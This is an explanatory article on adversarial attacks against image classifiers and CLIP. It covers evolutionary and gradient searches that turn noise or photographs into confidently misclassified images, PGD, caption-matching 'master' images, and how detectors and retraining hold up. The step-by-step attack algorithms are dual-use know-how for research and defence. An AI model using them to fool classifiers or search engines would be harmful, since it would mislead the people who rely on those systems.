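# Adversarial false positives made from noise and from natural images

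## What a false positive is and what a base image is

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. The network learns the classes from labelled photographs and gives each answer with a confidence between 0 and 1. By 2014 researchers had found two ways to get confident wrong answers from networks that do well on ordinary test photographs. One is to build a picture that people see as static or an abstract pattern but the network labels as a familiar object. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) named these pictures fooling images. The other is to make a perturbed photograph, which is a real photograph changed so little that people still see the same thing but the network's label changes.

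Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2017), in *Adversarial Robustness*, applied the same procedure to eight photographs that the network GoogLeNet classified correctly (including a hummingbird, a submarine and a wine bottle) and to two squares of uniform random noise. They changed the pixels of each image slightly until the network labelled it "goldfish". Averaged over all the target classes they tried, the altered photographs scored about 0.99 for visual similarity to the originals, where 1 is a perfect match, and the altered noise scored 0.999. A person therefore still sees a hummingbird and a patch of static, while the network labels both as goldfish.

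Their search stopped at the first step where the label flipped, whatever the confidence, so the pair shares a label but not necessarily high confidence. False positives made from either noise or natural images can easily reach high confidence, though. Nguyen's team produced static-like images for 45 ImageNet classes at 99% confidence or more (ImageNet is a collection of over a million photographs, divided here into 1,000 classes). Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, perturbed small colour photographs and got an average confidence of 96.6% in the wrong labels.

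A base image is the picture from which an attack or a test starts. Of the two goldfish examples, the hummingbird started from a natural image, meaning a photograph of a real scene, and the other started from noise.

Noise and photographs also differ in how much an attacker may usually change them. A photograph has to stay recognisable, so the attacker works within a perturbation budget, a cap on the change to each pixel or on the total distance from the base image. Noise has no content to preserve, so it usually needs no such cap. Rozsa's noise needed very little change, but Nguyen's search could move any distance from its starting images.

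The hummingbird image has a correct label because a perturbed photograph keeps the label of the original. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) counts an image as misclassified if the output differs from the label people gave the clean starting image. A fooling image has no source class, in the terminology of *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), so it has no correct label.

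An altered image can inherit its original's label only while the change stays small. A large change can also make a natural base image look unnatural. Ding, Thakur and Li, in *AdvFoolGen*, generated images that keep some of a photograph's colours and shapes but are visibly different pictures. They first gave each image its original's label, then added other labels because they decided that using only the original was unfair to the defences under test. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A New Type of Adversarial Examples*, changed dataset images drastically while keeping the network's classification the same.

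The term "adversarial example" obscures these distinctions. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) acknowledges that the term has no standard definition and proposes one that covers any input an attacker designs to cause a mistake, whether or not it is a small change to a clean image. Under this definition, both the static and the hummingbird are adversarial examples.

### Where the confidence comes from

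The last layer of a typical classifier produces one raw score per class, and the scores can be any numbers at all. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities. If $z_i$ is the score for class $i$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

A classifier with three classes might give an image scores of 2 for cat, 5 for goldfish and 1 for truck. The exponentials of these scores are 7.4, 148.4 and 2.7, which add up to 158.5. Dividing each by that total gives 0.047, 0.936 and 0.017. The confidence is the largest of these, 94% for goldfish.

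Softmax divides each exponential by their total, so the three probabilities must sum to one. This is harmless if every picture shows a cat, a goldfish or a truck. The probabilities depend only on the gaps between scores, so subtracting ten from each score, giving −8, −5 and −9, leaves them unchanged. A picture can therefore score badly on all three classes and still get a 94% probability for goldfish, as long as the gaps are the same. Widening the gaps makes the top probability higher still. Doubling the original scores to 4, 10 and 2 raises it from 94% to 99.7%.

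Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, attribute much of neural networks' unwarranted confidence to the fast-growing exponential in the softmax function. Their handwritten-digit classifier gave random Gaussian noise an average confidence of 91%. They conclude that a softmax probability is a poor direct measure of confidence, but that it can still be used to detect unfamiliar images because it tends to be lower on them than on correctly classified ones.

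A network with no output for "none of these" has to assign every image to a class. Before any attack, GoogLeNet with its ordinary softmax layer labelled Rozsa's two squares of noise "velvet" and "window screen", which are not absurd labels for static. The obvious fix is to give each class its own yes-or-no output, a sigmoid $1/(1+e^{-z})$, without requiring the outputs to sum to one. The goldfish score of −5 then becomes a probability of 0.7%, and the answer is effectively "nothing here".

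Letting the network reject every class helps somewhat in practice. Goodfellow and his co-authors tested a digit classifier on pure noise and counted an error whenever it gave any class more than 50%. The error rate was 98.35% with softmax and 68% with separate sigmoids, which had an average confidence of 87.9% on their mistakes. Forced choice is therefore only part of the problem, because noise often produced a high score for at least one class even when the network was free to reject them all.

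*Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) replaced softmax with OpenMax, a layer that includes an "unknown" output. OpenMax stores the average pattern of class scores for the correctly classified training images of each class, and moves probability to "unknown" when a new image's pattern is far from that average. It labeled Rozsa's untouched noise as unknown, but the goldfish described above came from the OpenMax version of GoogLeNet. When the attack targeted the stored averages, it could reach about 95% of the 1,000 classes from either square of noise.

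### False positives and false negatives

In testing, a false positive is a report that something is present when it is absent, and a false negative is a failure to detect something that is present. Yuan, He and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples*, apply these terms to attacks. In their malware example, a false positive is harmless software flagged as malware, and a false negative is malware that goes undetected. For image classifiers, they count an image as a false positive if people cannot recognise it but the network assigns it to a class with high confidence. Most adversarial images are false negatives under this scheme, because people can recognise the object and the network cannot. Their taxonomy lists seventeen attack papers under false negative and one, Nguyen's, under false positive. Nguyen's is also the only entry with no measure of perturbation.

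The scheme fits a two-way decision, such as whether a file is malware, better than a choice among a thousand classes. When a network classifies a perturbed image of a hummingbird as a goldfish, it misses a hummingbird and also reports a goldfish that is not there. Whether this matters as a miss or as a false alarm depends on who is relying on the answer. For someone searching for goldfish, both base images, the hummingbird and the static, can yield false positives.

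Papers on attack detection use "false positive" differently. An attack detector decides whether somebody has tampered with the input, so a false positive is a clean image flagged as an attack. *Feature Squeezing* (2017), for instance, compares the network's output on a picture with its output on a simplified copy (with fewer colour levels, say) and treats a large difference as a sign of tampering. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) sets its threshold using only clean images, so that no more than a chosen share of them, such as 2%, are flagged. *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (2026) reports a false-positive rate of 87.2% on heavily compressed images and 6.7% on high-quality ones. These figures measure how often JPEG compression sets off the detector, not how often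 a classifier labels noise as an object.

### Three things people do with noise

"We tested it on noise" can describe three quite different experiments.

An image can consist entirely of noise. Goodfellow's 98.35% figure comes from feeding 10,000 samples of Gaussian noise straight into the classifier, with no attacker or search. This kind of test measures how the network responds to arbitrary input, and the tester has little control over which class it outputs. In Goodfellow's experiment on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes), nearly half of the false positives on noise were "frog" and none were "airplane".

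A search for a particular class can also start from noise. From the same sort of Gaussian sample, one small step in the direction that raises the airplane probability produced an "airplane" 24.7% of the time. Averaged over the ten classes, a single step succeeded 75.3% of the time. A network that handles plain noise correctly can still fail on noise altered this way. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit network until its error on plain Gaussian noise was zero, but it still misclassified noise with one such step added.

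Finally, a tester can add noise to a real picture. Random noise is a weak attack because its changes to the pixels raise any given score about as often as they lower it, so their effects mostly cancel. For the same reason, training on random noise does little to protect a classifier from deliberate attacks. Goodfellow's ordinary digit network got 89.4% of deliberately perturbed digits wrong. Training with random changes of the same size at every pixel lowered that figure only to 86.2%, while training on the deliberate perturbations lowered it to 17.9%. Added noise is more useful for checking whether attack detectors raise false alarms, since no attacker made the change. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) set a detector to flag 5% of clean images and then added random noise that left the classifier's answer unchanged. The detector flagged 4.77% of images with noise of 4 steps on the 255-step pixel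 scale, and 17.51% with noise of 32 steps.

### How to score a detector

An out-of-distribution image is one unlike the training data, such as noise or a photograph of something that belongs to none of the classes. An out-of-distribution detector is meant to reject these images before the classifier labels them. It gives each image a score, often the softmax confidence, then accepts images that reach a threshold and rejects the rest.

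Suppose a detector scores twenty photographs of trained classes. Ten get 0.95, nine get 0.80 and one gets 0.40. Five images from outside those classes get 0.30, 0.50, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.90.

The false-positive rate at 95% detection is the share of outside images that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of the trained-class photographs. A lower rate is better. Nineteen of the twenty photographs score 0.80 or more, so the threshold is 0.80. One in five outside images scores at least that high, so the rate is 20%.

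The area under the ROC curve, or AUROC, does not depend on a choice of threshold. The curve plots the share of trained-class images accepted against the share of outside images accepted as the threshold varies. Its area equals the chance that a randomly chosen trained-class image scores higher than a randomly chosen outside one. There are 100 such pairs here, and the trained-class image scores higher in 87, so the AUROC is 87%. Random scoring gives 50% on average, and perfect separation gives 100%. The AUROC and the false-positive rate respond to different failures. If the outside image that scored 0.90 had scored 0.99 instead, the AUROC would drop to 77% while the false-positive rate stayed at 20%.

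The word "positive" is easy to misread here too. Three papers count trained-class images as the positives, as in the calculation above: *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017), *How to train your ViT for OOD Detection* (2024) and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026). In these papers, a false positive is an outside image that the detector accepts.

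Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, count the outside images as positives, so their false-positive rate is the share of ordinary images wrongly rejected when the detector catches 95% of the outside images. With only five outside images, the detector has to catch all five to reach 95%. It would therefore have to reject every image scoring 0.90 or below, including ten of the twenty good photographs, for a false-positive rate of 50%. The other convention gives 20% for the same scores. The small sample exaggerates this gap, but figures from the two conventions are not comparable at any sample size. The AUROC is 87% under both.

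### Photographs of things not on the list

Besides noise and photographs of trained classes, there are photographs of things a given classifier has never learned, and most photographs in the world are of this kind. Bendale and Boult give the example of an unaltered picture of rocks that their network labelled "baseball". People can tell what the picture shows, but the right answer is not on the classifier's list, so any class the network outputs is a false positive. An attacker can also use such a photograph as a base image and push it towards a chosen class within a budget. The resulting false positive then differs from the original photograph by a small, measurable amount.

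| Base image | True label | Limit on change | Appearance to people | What counts as success for the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | None | Usually none, since there is nothing to preserve | Static, or abstract pattern after some kinds of search | The classifier gives any class, or a chosen class, high confidence |
| Photograph of a trained class | Yes, and it is on the classifier's list | A fixed perturbation budget | The same photograph, perhaps slightly grainy | The label changes to any wrong class, or to a chosen one |
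| Photograph of an untrained class | Yes, but it is missing from the classifier's list | No change needed; a budget if an attacker alters it | An ordinary photograph | The classifier names a class with high confidence, or a detector accepts the image as familiar |

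## How a confident image is made from noise

Turning static into an image that a network confidently labels "lion" or "motorcycle" requires a search, with a way to change the image, a score for each change and a stopping point. In 2014, Nguyen and colleagues tried three searches against two networks, LeNet and AlexNet. LeNet is a small network that reads handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset with an error rate of 0.94%. AlexNet sorts photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes with an error rate of 42.6%.

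Two of the searches used evolutionary algorithms, which make randomly altered copies (mutants) of candidate images and keep the ones that score better. These are black-box methods, meaning they use only the network's output probabilities. The third search, gradient ascent, is a white-box method because it uses the network's internal weights to work out how to change each pixel.

Both evolutionary searches used MAP-Elites, an algorithm that evolves images for every class at once and stores the best one so far for each. At each step it picks a stored image at random, mutates it and runs the mutant through the network. The mutant replaces the stored image for any class in which it gets a higher probability, so a mutant of the best "lizard" can become the best "starfish". The score is only the network's confidence, so looking like a lizard to a person doesn't improve an image's score. The search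 stops after a fixed number of generations (batches of mutants), whatever confidence it has reached.

### Evolving static

For the first search, the team stored each image as a list of pixel values. A 28-by-28 digit has 784 values, and a 256-by-256 colour image has 196,608 because each pixel has a hue, a saturation and a brightness. All the values started as uniform random noise. Each value in a new mutant had a 10% chance of changing by a random amount, and this rate halved every 1,000 generations.

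For every MNIST digit, the search took fewer than 50 generations to produce static that LeNet labelled as that digit with at least 99.99% confidence. The runs ended at generation 200, when the median confidence was 99.99%.

The team suspected that LeNet was easy to fool because MNIST has only 60,000 training images. The same search did much worse against AlexNet, which had been trained on 1.3 million photographs. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence across the 1,000 classes was 21.59%, and only 45 classes reached 99%.

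The search itself may explain part of this. If the mutation rate kept halving on schedule, a mutant had almost 20,000 changed values at the start of the run but only about one by generation 14,000. From generation 15,000 on, more than half of the mutants would have been exact copies of their parents. A low score after 20,000 generations therefore does not prove that AlexNet resists static.

### Evolving patterns

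The second search used the same algorithm and score but stored each image as a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small network that acts as a formula, taking a pixel's coordinates and returning its colour. CPPNs are built from simple functions such as sines and bell curves, so their images tend to have stripes, symmetry and repetition. For example, if the brightness at horizontal position $x$ is $\sin(20x)$, the image is a row of vertical stripes. Changing 20 to 40 doubles the number of stripes across the whole picture, whereas a mutation to a raw-pixel image has no such large-scale effect.

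Mutations changed each CPPN's weights, functions and connections. The CPPNs started with as few parts as possible and gained more over time, so the search tried simple patterns first.

Nguyen's team had hoped that this search would produce recognisable pictures. On a website called PicBreeder, people had used CPPNs to breed images that resemble real objects by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. The team's search instead selected images by the network's confidence, and it produced mostly abstract patterns. LeNet classified them with 99.99% confidence after a few generations. On ImageNet, the median confidence reached 88.11% after 5,000 generations, a quarter as many as the static images had.

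For comparison, the network's median confidence was 60.3% on 50,000 real validation photographs and 86.7% on those it labelled correctly. It was therefore about as confident about a typical evolved pattern as about a photograph it classified correctly.

The patterned images often contained some feature of their class, such as red stitching on white for "baseball". Many repeated one element, and removing some of the copies often lowered the classifier's confidence slightly.

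The search did worst on cat and dog classes. Nguyen's team offered two explanations but did not test which was right. One is that ImageNet has so many photographs of cats and dogs that the network learned these classes better. The other is that softmax makes classes compete for probability. A pattern that raises the score for "Japanese spaniel" will probably raise "Blenheim spaniel" too, and neither can get near 100% while the two split the probability.

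### Gradient ascent

The third search changes every pixel at once. Nguyen's team started from the average of the ImageNet photographs, which is nearly blank, and added a trace of random noise. They computed how a small change to each pixel would affect the probability of the target class, adjusted all the pixels to raise that probability, and repeated this until it reached 99.99%. The resulting images were mostly unrecognisable and looked different from both kinds of evolved image.

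Penalising extreme or finely speckled pixels made these images easier to recognise. Moving pixel values slightly towards the average at every step lowered the mean confidence to 98.6%. With stronger blurring, many classes never reached 99% confidence.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, give a version that starts from pure noise, called projected gradient ascent. For a target class $c$, it works as follows:

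1. Draw every pixel value at random, uniformly between 0 and 1. Call this image $x_0$.
2. Run the current image $x_t$ through the network and read off the probability $p_c(x_t)$. Stop if it has reached the threshold, usually 0.9.
3. Compute the gradient of $\ln p_c(x_t)$ with respect to the pixels. This gives the direction in which the log-probability rises fastest.
4. Take a step of size $\alpha$ in that direction, then reset any value below 0 to 0 and any value above 1 to 1:

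$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\big(x_t + \alpha \nabla_x \ln p_c(x_t)\big)$$

5. Return to step 2, and give up after a fixed maximum number of steps.

"Projected" refers to the resetting in step 4, which keeps the result a valid image. The algorithm does not limit how far the image can move from the original noise.

The gradient in step 3 has a simple form at the network's last layer. If $z_j$ is the raw score for class $j$, then

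$$\frac{\partial \ln p_c}{\partial z_c} = 1 - p_c, \qquad \frac{\partial \ln p_c}{\partial z_j} = -p_j \quad (j \neq c)$$

In the earlier three-class example, the probabilities were 0.047 for cat, 0.936 for goldfish and 0.017 for truck. With truck as the target, the gradient is +0.983 for the truck score, −0.936 for goldfish and −0.047 for cat. The step therefore mainly raises the truck score and lowers the goldfish score. Cat has little effect on the step because its probability was already low. Working backwards through the layers turns these three numbers into a change for every pixel.

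Taking the logarithm matters most at the start, when $p_c$ is small. The gradient of $p_c$, which Nguyen's team followed, equals $p_c$ times the gradient of $\ln p_c$. If the target class starts at a probability of 0.001, the first step along the gradient of $p_c$ moves the image only a thousandth as far as a step along the gradient of $\ln p_c$ with the same step size $\alpha$.

Salvatore and colleagues ran the algorithm on 18 networks that classify CIFAR-10 images. On an ordinary network, the resulting images looked like static. On the networks most resistant to perturbed photographs, a few images were recognisable horses, dogs and deer. The search was also harder on these networks. Some searches required momentum (carrying over part of the previous step) or added noise, and for two combinations of network and class the search never reached the threshold. The team left out networks whose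 defences hide the gradient, so the results do not cover every kind of defence.

### Transfer to other networks

A fooling image is more useful to an attacker if it also works on networks that weren't used to make it. Nguyen and colleagues tested whether patterned images do this, first using pairs of networks that differed only in their random starting weights. The second network gave the same label as the first to 64.4% of the ImageNet images and 46.0% of the MNIST images. Both networks gave the same label with at least 99% confidence to only 6.1% of the ImageNet images and 27.3% of the MNIST images.

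Changing the architecture reduced transfer further. AlexNet gave the intended label to 20.7% of the images evolved on GoogLeNet, and GoogLeNet gave it to 17.3% of those evolved on AlexNet. Random guessing among 1,000 classes would give 0.1%, so the networks clearly had something in common, but most of the images worked only on the network they were evolved on.

Low transfer suggests requiring several networks to agree as a defence. To test this, the team averaged the confidence of AlexNet, GoogLeNet and CaffeNet and evolved patterns to raise that average. After 4,000 generations, 231 of the 1,000 classes had images with an average confidence of at least 90%, and the median was 65.2%. If the average is at least 90%, none of the three networks can have given less than 70%, so these images fooled all of them. However, CaffeNet is a slight modification of AlexNet, so the ensemble was less varied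 than one with three distinct designs.

### Retraining on fooling images

Another defence is to train the network to label fooling images as "fooling image". Nguyen and colleagues added this class, trained a new network and then ran the patterned search against it.

On MNIST they did this repeatedly. They first put 6,000 patterned images in the new class, then added 1,000 in each later round, always including images that had fooled the latest network. By the fifteenth network, fooling images made up about a quarter of the training set. The median confidence for newly evolved images fell to 72.5% against the fourth network and 76.1% against the seventh, but it recovered each time and was 99.15% at the end. Accuracy on real digits hardly changed.

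On ImageNet, one round of retraining cut the median confidence of newly made patterned images from 88.1% to 11.7%. The team had added 9,000 patterned images as a new class, about seven times as many as in a normal class. Retraining without this extra weight on the new class did not prevent fooling. The network's error rate on ordinary photographs stayed at 42.6%.

Nguyen's team suspected that the difference arises because CPPN images are easier to tell apart from photographs than from handwritten digits, which also consist of simple strokes and shapes. To check this, they gave the retrained ImageNet network 70 recognisable pictures from PicBreeder, of a kind it had never seen, and it put 45 of them in the fooling class. The network had therefore learned to spot the style of CPPN images in general, including recognisable ones. This helps against an attacker who keeps using CPPNs, but it is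 weak evidence of protection against static or any other kind of image.

Ding and colleagues tried retraining a network to resist their visibly altered pictures, which a generator makes from a photograph and a layer of noise. After the network was retrained on CIFAR-10, five standard attacks on photographs succeeded 8–10% of the time, while the generator's images still succeeded 27–58% of the time. This comparison favours the generator, because the retraining used 50,000 images from each standard attack, as many as there were originals, but only 5,000 from the generator.

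### Newer networks and nearly blank images

AlexNet dates from 2012, and better classifiers might not have this problem. *SPOOF* (Gupta, Adami and Dolson, 2025) repeated both evolutionary searches on AlexNet and on two later ImageNet networks, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. ResNet-50 is convolutional, like AlexNet, but much deeper. ViT-B/16, from 2020, is a transformer that processes an image as a grid of small patches.

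They also introduced a simpler search called SPOOF. It starts from an all-black image and handles one target class at a time. At each step it picks a random pixel and a random colour channel (red, green or blue), replaces the value there with a random one and runs the image through the network. It keeps the change if the target's probability has gone up and undoes it otherwise. It repeats this 50,000 times, without using a population of images or a gradient.

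The table gives the median confidence across the 1,000 classes and the average number of queries per class. A query is one image run through the network.

| Network | Patterns, 2,000 queries | Patterns, 50,000 queries | Static, 8,000 queries | Static, 50,000 queries | SPOOF, 50,000 queries | Pixels changed by SPOOF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 90.8% | 99.2% | 25.9% | 99.9% | 96.9% | 2.35% |
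| ResNet-50 | 51.6% | 81.8% | 28.7% | 79.5% | 98.0% | 1.25% |
| ViT-B/16 | 79.5% | 92.4% | 95.1% | 99.5% | 99.6% | 3.62% |

The smaller query counts for patterns and static match those of the 2014 experiments, and the AlexNet results are close to the original 88.11% for patterns and 21.59% for static. With 50,000 queries, though, static does as well as patterns on AlexNet, so the large gap in 2014 was at least partly due to how long the team searched. Patterns reach high confidence on AlexNet in fewer queries, but the longer AlexNet run took 74 hours for patterns and only about 2 for static.

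On ViT-B/16, static did better than patterns at equal query counts, and even the shorter static search reached a median of 95%. SPOOF reached the same median after about 13,700 queries. ViT-B/16, the most recent of the three designs, was therefore the easiest to fool with unstructured pixels. ResNet-50 was the hardest to fool with both of the older searches.

The SPOOF images are almost entirely black, because changing 1.25% of a 224-by-224 image alters roughly 630 of its 50,176 pixels. According to Gupta and colleagues, an earlier method that also changed only a few pixels on a blank image worked on smaller datasets but failed on ImageNet.

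The medians don't show that SPOOF failed to reach high confidence for a minority of classes on the two convolutional networks, even after 50,000 queries. Its mean confidence was 79.5% on ResNet-50 and 75.4% on AlexNet, compared with 99.4% on ViT-B/16.

The search also worked best when it started from a black image. White was a little slower, and random static was the slowest. A network can therefore look more resistant in a test that starts from static than in one that starts from a blank image, even if the search and the number of queries are the same.

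Gupta's team also repeated the retraining test, adding a class of 12,000 fooling images to each network. Retraining clearly worked only against static on ResNet-50, where the median confidence fell from 79.5% to 2.6%. Static still scored above 99% on the other two networks. Confidence in the patterns fell slightly on AlexNet and ViT-B/16 and rose on ResNet-50. SPOOF ended above 97% on all three networks, but the team had tripled its budget to 150,000 queries because confidence was still rising at 50,000.

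Retraining seems to have helped much less here than in 2014, when the figure fell to 11.7%, but the two tests differed in how much of the network could change. Nguyen's team trained a whole new AlexNet for about ten days, while Gupta's team retrained only the last layer for ten passes through the data, so the network could only reweight features it already computed. With this limited retraining, the figure for patterns against AlexNet fell only from 90.8% to 84.0%. The newer test shows that retraining the last layer alone does not fix the problem, but it does not show how a fully retrained ViT-B/16 would do.

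### Images that match many captions

CLIP, a model from OpenAI, scores how well an image matches a caption instead of choosing from a fixed list of classes. It turns the image and the caption into vectors, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them. Vectors that point the same way would score 1, but in practice a good match gets only about 0.3. An image search engine built on CLIP returns the pictures that score highest for the user's words, so a false positive is an irrelevant image at the top of the results.

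Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, looked for single images that would match many captions at once. If $s(x, c)$ is the score of image $x$ with caption $c$, their search maximises

$$\min_{c \in C} s(x, c)$$

over a chosen set of captions $C$. Each step improves the caption that currently matches worst, so the image cannot succeed by matching one caption extremely well and neglecting the others.

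The first experiment used the titles of ten famous paintings. Each painting scored between 0.27 and 0.33 with its own title. An image that started as random noise and was adjusted along the gradient for 1,000 steps scored about 0.54 with all ten titles. A search for the *Mona Lisa* or *Guernica* in a collection containing this image would return it first and the painting second.

The team then made one image from noise to target 25 ImageNet classes at once. It outscored 99.92% of the real validation photographs of those classes. It also outscored 87.3% of the photographs in the other 975 classes, probably because many of those classes are related to the 25.

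A black-box version outscored 97.92% of the photographs in the targeted classes. Evolving 150,528 pixel values would have been too slow, so the team evolved a code of 3,136 numbers that part of the image generator Stable Diffusion turns into a picture. The search still took 50,000 rounds of about 28 candidates each, so CLIP scored about 1.4 million images.

A third version started from an existing picture and could change each pixel value by at most 15 steps out of 255. The resulting image outscored 99.76% of the photographs and still looked much like the original, with some visible artefacts. This version worked poorly with a limit of 10 steps or fewer. The same method succeeded against BLIP and SigLIP, two newer models of the same general kind.

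Salvatore and colleagues also ran their algorithm against CLIP, with one caption at a time and a target score of 0.6. Ordinary noise scored about 0.25 with simple captions. The search produced images that reached 0.6 for "a photo of a bedroom" and for a string of random letters, which no real photograph could match. These images all looked like static.

Retraining CLIP had much the same result as retraining on MNIST. Freiberger and colleagues added a special label for noise and fooling images, and kept evolving the fooling image while the model trained. The retrained model gave low scores to noise and to the old fooling images, but a new image evolved from scratch scored about as high as real photographs.

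Another defence, which moved CLIP's image vectors and caption vectors closer together, worked better. The two groups sit in separate regions, which is why even good matches score only about 0.3. The team chose a shift that kept most of the model's accuracy. The old fooling images then outscored no more than 3.2% of the photographs. New ones made against the shifted model outscored between 39% and 63%, depending on the method, so the shift weakened the attack without stopping it.

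Later attacks on CLIP have tried to preserve image quality. *FoCLIP* (2025) raises an image's score for a chosen caption while also optimising its visual quality. Converting these images to greyscale cuts their scores by 63.2% on average, compared with 8.5% for unaltered images. A detector that uses this difference was up to 91% accurate.

### Static that began as a photograph

An image that looks like noise can be made from a photograph. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, starts from a photograph that the network classifies correctly and searches for an image at least a set distance away from it. Each step of the search adjusts the pixels to keep the original label's probability high, then pushes the image further from the photograph if it is still too close. On CIFAR-10, the resulting images look like coloured noise, but the network still gives them the original label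 with a confidence of about 1.0.

Borji also measured how often a second network with a different architecture gave these images the same label. The rate was about 97% on MNIST, 36% on CIFAR-10 and 10% on ImageNet. He argues that on simple data the altered image keeps some of the structure that defines its class, which other networks can also use, while on complex data what remains is specific to the network under attack.

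## How a confident error is made from a photograph

An attack on a photograph has to keep the picture recognisable, so the size of the change becomes part of the search. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, wrote this down as an optimisation problem. Take a photograph $x$ with $m$ pixel values between 0 and 1, a classifier $f$ and a wrong label $l$. The task is to find the smallest change $r$ that produces the label:

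$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m$$

The exact answer is hard to compute for a neural network, so the team minimised $c|r| + \mathrm{loss}_f(x+r, l)$ instead. The loss is large when the network gives $l$ a low probability, and $c$ sets how much the size of the change counts. They tried different values of $c$ to find a small change that still produced the label.

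"Intriguing properties of neural networks" describes changes to photographs of various things that made AlexNet label them "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065, or about 1.7 steps on the 255-step pixel scale. The paper reports such a change for every image tried, on every network studied.

Random changes did far less damage than deliberate ones. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 made handwritten digits hardly readable, yet the classifier still got 51% of them right. Deliberate changes about a sixteenth of that size reduced its accuracy to 0%. Other networks also misclassified some of the deliberately altered digits. A network with 100 units in each hidden layer misclassified 20.3% of the digits altered for a network with 200, but made no errors on digits with slightly larger random noise.

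### Projected gradient descent

Szegedy's search looks for the smallest change that works. Most later tests fix a perturbation budget first and look for the most damaging image inside it, usually by projected gradient descent (PGD). *Improving Deep Learning Model Robustness Against Adversarial Attack* (2022) describes PGD as a multi-step version of the fast gradient sign method, which is the single step that Goodfellow and colleagues used. Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019), in *Better the Devil you Know*, write one step towards a target class $T$ as

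$$x^{t} = \Pi_{\mathcal{H}}\big(x^{t-1} - \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x}\, \ell(x^{t-1}, T))\big)$$

Here $x^0$ is the base image and $\ell$ is a loss that falls as the network becomes more confident in $T$. Taking the sign discards the gradient's size, so every value with a nonzero gradient moves by the same amount, $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi_{\mathcal{H}}$ then returns the image to the set $\mathcal{H}$ of allowed images.

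When the budget limits how far each value can change, the projection clips each value to its allowed range. Suppose the limit is 8 steps out of 255 and $\alpha$ is 2 steps. A value that starts at 100 can range from 92 to 108. Four upward moves take it to 108. A fifth would take it to 110, so the projection returns it to 108. A value that starts at 251 can rise only to 255, the maximum brightness. The gradient search from pure noise described earlier restricted values only to the range from 0 to 255.

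The formula describes a targeted attack, which succeeds only if the network predicts the class the attacker chose. An untargeted attack uses the loss for the correct label and adds the step instead of subtracting it. This makes the correct label less likely, and any wrong label counts as a success.

PGD is also part of adversarial training, the best-known defence. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Madry and colleagues used PGD during training to search for a high-loss version of each image within the budget, then adjusted the network's weights to label that altered image correctly.

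### How far the budget reaches

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colours each, which makes 3,072 values between 0 and 1. If PGD moves every value by the full 8/255, the squared distance from the base image is

$$3072 \times \left(\tfrac{8}{255}\right)^2 \approx 3.02$$

For two independent images of uniform random noise, the squared difference between corresponding values averages 1/6, so the squared distance between the images averages 3,072/6 = 512. This is about 170 times the attack's maximum squared distance. In ordinary distance, the attack can move an image at most 1.74 from its base, while two random images are typically about 22.6 apart.

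With a budget of 8/255, PGD searches only images very close to the base image, so it can't turn static into a photograph, or one photograph into another. A test that starts only from photographs of trained classes measures the network's behaviour near those photographs, and the result may not hold elsewhere.

### Photographs from outside the trained classes

An attacker who uses an unaltered photograph of something outside the trained classes can't choose which class the network reports, and the confidence is often modest. In tests by Sehwag and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 network's average confidence on unaltered ImageNet photographs ranged from 0.01 to 0.29, depending on the class. On Gaussian noise, it ranged from 0.00 to 0.97. PGD raised the average confidence to at least 0.99 for every target class and every set of base images.

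The full study used 11 networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. For each training set, the team took base images from the other two datasets, VOC12 (another photograph collection), 10,000 photographs collected online and 10,000 images of Gaussian noise. They made sure the outside photographs showed none of the trained classes. All the attacks were targeted, partly because an outside image has no correct label to move away from.

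Against an undefended CIFAR-10 network, attacks starting from photographs inside and outside the trained classes both reached 100% success as the budget grew. The choice of base image mattered much more when the network had a defence. The middle columns below give the share of altered images that reached a randomly chosen class on two adversarially trained networks. The last two columns give the share that got past ODIN, Liang, Li and Srikant's out-of-distribution detector, on a CIFAR-10 network without adversarial training.

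| Base images | MNIST network, limit 0.3 | CIFAR-10 network, limit 8/255 | Past ODIN, limit 8/255 | Past ODIN, limit 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 1.5% | 5.1% | 72.6% | 99.8% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 97.6% | 22.9% | not applicable | not applicable |
| ImageNet photographs | 97.2% | 44.9% | 68.8% | 97.4% |
| VOC12 photographs | 99.3% | 54.9% | 74.4% | 97.4% |
| Online photographs | 95.4% | 46.3% | 81.6% | 98.7% |
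| Gaussian noise | 100% | 87.9% | 0% | 4.2% |

Adversarial training on digits protected the digit network almost completely against altered digits, but hardly at all against altered photographs or noise. The CIFAR-10 network kept some of its protection on photographs from outside its dataset but lost most of it on noise. Its average confidence on the noise images that fooled it was 0.86.

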